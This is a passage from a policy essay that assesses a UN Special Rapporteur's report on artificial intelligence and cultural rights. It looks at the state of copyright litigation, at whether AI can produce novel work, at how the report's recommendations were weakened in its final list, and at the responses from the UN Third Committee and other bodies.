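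The omission leaves readers with the impression that American courts had sided with rights holders, when by then they were divided. It also affects her claim that the cases "involve big companies fighting over who will control and benefit from" creative work. That is true of the record labels' suits against the music generators Suno and Udio, but individual authors had brought the cases against Anthropic and Meta. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. The Meta ruling would have helped her argument about artists' incomes, because the judge took seriously a very close idea, that AI could flood the market with competing books and so destroy the incentive to write.

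American law is still unsettled. Cooke (2026) explains in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* that authors and newspapers were still fighting OpenAI over fair use in early November 2026, and that the music industry had filed a brief in the case because its own lawsuits depend on the same question. Warner, one of the parties to the music cases, changed course and reached an agreement with Suno in November 2025.

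Xanthaki also mentions Getty Images' lawsuit in London against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims, though Getty won a narrow point about its watermarks. So the court never decided whether British law allows developers to train on copyrighted pictures, and the case is less useful to either side than it appeared in July 2025.

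### Does AI only repeat what is likely?

Xanthaki writes that AI can learn only from what already exists and infers what comes next from "the most likely (or the most mainstream) occurrences". Later she calls it "an automatic and repetitive copy or imitation of human creativity". These claims are about what AI produces, so they can be tested against evidence. She also denies that AI is creative on the basis of the Saudi definition, which ties creativity to consciousness and agency, so nothing AI produces could refute it.

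The factual claim has a basis in how the systems work. A language model learns from existing text how probable each next word is, then picks words one at a time. Miltner and colleagues conclude that AI looks for the statistical average, whereas a human creator looks for "the outlier". But a series of probable words doesn't have to add up to an average work, because each word's probability depends on all the text before it, and a long series can produce something new. Developers also train many models further by rewarding correct answers, which pushes them away from simply imitating typical text.

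Open problems in mathematics are a clean test because there is no existing proof to copy. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an AI research system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for many years. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. The system found the proof on the third day of its run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the argument and that human experts have worked through and understood it.

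Xanthaki was writing about what AI is able to do at all, and a proof that came 16 months after her report shows that she was wrong on that point. She could not have known about the proof, but she can't dismiss it as mere science, since she says in paragraph 9 that creativity "spans science, engineering, literature, business innovation and everyday problem-solving".

Success in mathematics shows that AI can learn from existing work and still produce something new, as people do. It doesn't show that AI writes good novels. People posed the problem, and a system that works on proofs has an advantage that a novelist doesn't have, because a computer can check a proof but not a poem.

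None of this refutes the definition, but it supports Xanthaki's argument less than she needs it to. Even if AI can't be creative because it has no intentions, a television producer may still replace a composer with it. The evidence about uniformity doesn't depend on AI being unable to produce anything new either, since a model can find a proof that no mathematician had thought of and still give ten thousand people much the same idea for a short story.

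## What the report recommended and what UN bodies did next

For AI, Xanthaki adapts the "cultural rights approach" of her heritage report and gives it seven elements. In shortened form:

1. AI tools serve human creativity instead of replacing it, and leave people the space they need to create.
2. Developers take cultural diversity into account or face penalties, and employ culturally diverse teams from several disciplines as a minimum.
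3. Developers program their systems to prevent and redress discrimination, and are open about their data so that others can find biases.
4. States pay particular attention to children, minorities, Indigenous Peoples, women and persons with disabilities.
5. People whose data developers use take part in decisions, and Indigenous Peoples and local populations give their free, prior and informed consent.
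6. Human rights impact assessments come before deployment, and communities and creators share in the benefits.
7. Humans control and evaluate AI tools, and victims of violations have accessible remedies.

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that a community gives without pressure, before a project starts and knowing what it involves.

A regulator could check fairly easily whether companies followed some of the recommendations, such as assessing a model's effects on human rights before releasing it. It is much harder to judge whether a tool leaves people enough space to create. Xanthaki wants AI to serve human creativity and not replace it, but a single use of a tool can do both. If a café owner who can't play an instrument makes a jingle with a music generator, she creates something she couldn't have made before, but a local composer loses a small commission.

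Xanthaki's broad idea of creativity adds to the difficulty. She wants states to protect space for creativity in all human activities, including ordinary jobs, and few uses of AI would fall outside that. She also demands human control but doesn't say how much is enough, so a developer could claim to comply because its staff test each model before release.

### What changed in the final list

Xanthaki's report ends with 15 recommendations to governments and nine to everyone involved in developing and running AI. Among other things, she wants governments to support art made without AI, teach people to use AI critically, and ensure that recommendation systems let people find work by underrepresented groups. She also wants governments to fund research on how AI affects human creativity, which is sensible because she had little such research to draw on.

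Several proposals are weaker in this list than they were earlier in the report, and some are missing from it.

| Earlier in the report | In the final recommendations |
|---|---|
| An opt-in model for the internet | Consent-based protocols, and authors' control over their data |
| A compensation fund, paid for by a tax on large AI platforms | Fair licensing and equitable pay, with no fund or tax |
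| Harmonized standards like those in the EU, as an alternative to the fund | Common standards for identifying AI-generated content |
| Penalties for neglecting cultural diversity | Accountability mechanisms, independent oversight and complaint procedures |
| Human rights impact assessments before deployment | Cultural rights impact assessments, with no stated timing |
| Transparency throughout the life of an AI system | The same |

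The change matters most for the rules on training data. In paragraph 24 Xanthaki writes that states must adopt an opt-in model, but in the recommendations she refers to consent and control without using the word "opt-in". A government could keep an opt-out rule and still claim to follow most of her advice, arguing that its artists already have control because they can object, even though Xanthaki calls the way opt-outs work in practice "very problematic". The phrase "free, prior and informed consent" does suggest opt-in, since nobody can give prior consent by failing to object, but she lists it as one of several ways to ensure that people can participate.

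Xanthaki only suggested the compensation fund, and she doesn't explain how it would fit with an opt-in rule. The two could conflict, because a fund might pay creators whether or not they had agreed to the use of their work, which an opt-in rule would let them refuse. A state could perhaps use a fund to pay for works that developers have already copied and an opt-in rule for any copied later, but she doesn't discuss this.

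She ends the same paragraph by saying there is no time to plan "lengthy and complex reforms", a point she takes from Mali's copyright office. A new tax on multinational companies would be both. She may have left it out of the final list for that reason, or because she wanted wording more governments could accept.

The wording on companies also has a gap. Xanthaki tells governments to require transparent and fair conduct from multinational enterprises "operating in the cultural and creative sectors". That clearly covers a film studio or a streaming service, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could say it works in another sector, although she worries most about such companies.

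Xanthaki also recommends safeguards against using AI to alter works in ways that misrepresent or discredit their "meaning, origin or intent". This may go too far, because parody often does that on purpose.

The recommendations are more favorable to AI than the rest of the report. Xanthaki writes in her summary that AI "restricts creativity in all its dimensions", but she also recommends open AI tools for culture and science, better access to AI infrastructure and training for creators in the Global South, and more collaboration between artists and AI experts.

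Xanthaki doesn't spell out that a community can't always have both good representation in AI systems and full control of its data. She objects that minorities and Indigenous Peoples are underrepresented in training data, so AI systems leave out their cultures or get them wrong. She also wants these communities to be able to refuse the use of their data. If the speakers of a small language refuse, AI systems will probably stay bad at it, though the community may reasonably prefer that to losing control of its stories.

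### Do AI rules leave out cultural rights?

The report's first recommendation to governments is that AI rules should protect cultural rights "explicitly and effectively". This responds to Xanthaki's complaint that most of the relevant international instruments mention fundamental rights but not cultural rights. Her examples include two non-binding documents, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. She also makes the broader claim that all initiatives on AI so far have "ignored cultural rights".

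Xanthaki's own report contains evidence against the broader version of the claim. She notes that the African Union's AI strategy highlights the risk that AI will appropriate and misrepresent Indigenous knowledge. She also accepts that the EU's AI Act covers transparency and copyright, though she says it doesn't guarantee implementation. Article 15 protects authors' material interests, so a law that helps them get paid protects part of a cultural right, whether or not legislators call it that.

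The lack of enforcement may also matter more than the missing references to cultural rights. If a treaty on AI mentioned them, campaigners and courts could cite it. But while Xanthaki describes UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as strongly rooted in human rights, she complains that nobody monitors whether AI developers follow its rule on avoiding discrimination. Adding a line about cultural rights to a text like that would do little for a painter whose work is already in a data set.

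### In the Third Committee

Although the report was submitted late, delegations had at least a month to read it before Xanthaki was due to present it to the General Assembly on 31 October 2025. It was public by 29 September, when NORRAG announced the presentation.

Azerbaijan supported her in the dialogue that Friday. Its delegate, Shahriyar Hajiyev, called her concerns about AI and cultural diversity "indeed alarming", according to the *Statement at the Third Committee of the eightieth session* (2025) from Azerbaijan's Permanent Mission to the United Nations. He spent most of his speech on Azerbaijan's own laws and its work on dialogue between cultures. He asked no question and did not take up any of her recommendations.

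Hajiyev also wanted people to develop and use AI in line with "the ethical norms established in societies", whereas Xanthaki wants them to follow international human rights law, which is supposed to protect an artist even when her own society disapproves of her. A government could cite established norms to justify having an AI system filter out that artist's work.

Cameroon brought up the report on the following Monday, 3 November, in a debate with the chair of the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, a group of experts that advises the Human Rights Council on the right of individuals and peoples to take part in development and benefit from it. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Third Committee, 37th plenary meeting* (2025), Cameroon's delegate referred to a study by the mechanism on AI, cultural rights and development. The delegate said the study had concluded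 that generative AI without oversight can undermine human creativity and make cultures more alike, particularly in developing countries. The delegate noted that Xanthaki shared this concern and asked how the mechanism could cooperate with her.

The chair replied that there was "seamless coordination" between the three UN bodies that work on the right to development, but he didn't mention Xanthaki. The question was a direct invitation to connect two pieces of UN work on nearly the same subject, though he had several others to answer and may have forgotten it.

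The timetable also left governments little time to draft a resolution based on the discussion. Xanthaki spoke on Friday, and at the start of Monday's meeting the Committee's chair reminded delegations that draft proposals on human rights questions were due by 1 p.m. the next day. A government that wanted to act on what she had said had the weekend and a day and a half to write a text and find support for it. Governments could have started earlier by working from the report, which was already public.

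### An independent expert's report

A Special Rapporteur's report has no legal force of its own, even when the Assembly discusses it. Two weeks before Xanthaki's session, Balakrishnan Rajagopal, the Special Rapporteur on adequate housing, explained the status of such reports to the same Committee, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Third Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025). India had accused him of using submissions "without verification", and Cuba had said that such experts must include only verified information. Rajagopal answered that "we are not issuing a UN report" and that, as an independent expert, he did not have to rely on official data. Where official data was missing or not credible, he said, he would use whatever met rigorous academic standards.

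The Secretary-General's note on the cover transmits Xanthaki's report to the Assembly but does not endorse it. Xanthaki often writes that states "must" do something, both when she is restating the law and when she is giving her own view of what it requires. The duty to respect the freedom to create comes from article 15, which binds every state that has ratified the Covenant. But when she writes that states must introduce an opt-in model, she is interpreting article 15, and a government can disagree with her without breaking the law.

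India's complaint would be awkward for Xanthaki, who also relied heavily on submissions. Rajagopal's defence works only if the data is good, and the income forecast and the survey of British creative workers would be hard to defend by his standard. Xanthaki was less likely to face such an attack because she directs most of her criticism at technology companies, which have no seat in the Committee, whereas Rajagopal had criticized India for evicting people. That probably also made her report easier for governments to welcome and to forget.

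### Other UN work on AI and culture

Farida Shaheed brought AI to the Third Committee before Xanthaki did. Shaheed, who had held the cultural rights mandate before becoming Special Rapporteur on the right to education, presented a report on AI in education in 2024. She called for "robust legal and ethical frameworks", according to the United Nations' *Promise of Artificial Intelligence Must Not Blind Us to Risks*. The Committee heard a report on cultural rights on the same day. Xanthaki cites more than a dozen UN reports related to AI but not Shaheed's, even though her own questionnaire asked about education and she recommends more training in the use of AI.

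The Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development had also started before Xanthaki, holding a discussion in Geneva on 29 October 2024, five months before her call for contributions. Carole Tongue spoke there for the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (Tongue, 2024, *Artificial intelligence, cultural rights and right to development*). Xanthaki's complaint that UN bodies have been "very slow" to address the effects of AI on creativity may be fair, but this body had already held a meeting with both AI and cultural rights in its title.

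Organizations were still sending contributions to the mechanism's study in November 2025, so Cameroon's delegate was probably describing a draft. In one contribution, the digital rights organizations APC and Derechos Digitales (2025) quote Xanthaki's observation that AI tools "are not neutral" to support their argument that AI favours dominant languages and forms of art. In her report, Xanthaki credits that sentence to a submission to her from Nicolás Madoery of FUTURX.

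The remark is reasonable, and Xanthaki had said much the same about digitalization in March, so she didn't depend on Madoery for the idea. Quoting a report like hers is one of its main uses for campaigners, because a Special Rapporteur has more authority than a fellow campaigner, but the quotation adds no evidence.

Contributors to the mechanism's study put more emphasis on unequal power between countries. The South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) warns that unregulated AI could widen global disparities and endanger the right to development. APC and Derechos Digitales connect the concentration of technological power with "cultural sovereignty".

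IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on technology and development, argues that people frame the debate about AI and cultural rights too narrowly. This would be a mostly unfair criticism of Xanthaki's account of the problem, because she describes data collection as a new form of colonialism and discusses languages, working conditions, AI's energy use and the few companies that control the infrastructure.

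The objection is stronger against her remedies. Xanthaki recommends open tools and fairer access to infrastructure, but doesn't say who should pay for them. She proposes no changes to competition law to reduce the market power she describes. Her final list also omits the tax on large platforms, which would at least have moved some money away from them.

UNESCO shares some of her concerns. In its 2025 global report on cultural policies, quoted by APC, it warns that AI poses new risks to cultural diversity and to the visibility of diverse cultural work. In July 2026 another UN body, the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, held a panel on AI. The European Union's statement, *Panel discussion on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), welcomes AI as a way to revive Indigenous languages and preserve heritage, but adds that it must not reinforce existing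 inequalities. Xanthaki holds similar views, but so do many other people, so this does not prove that she influenced UNESCO or the EU.

Xanthaki soon had other subjects to report on. In a discussion of nature conservation with the Human Rights Council on 3 March 2026, she argued that protecting biodiversity also requires protecting cultural diversity, according to Pulinets (2026), in *HRC61*. She then asked for contributions to a report on how to assess whether states are implementing cultural rights. Her AI report would have benefited from such a method, because its recommendations have no deadlines or indicators, and she names nobody to check whether governments follow them, for example by giving artists more control over training data.
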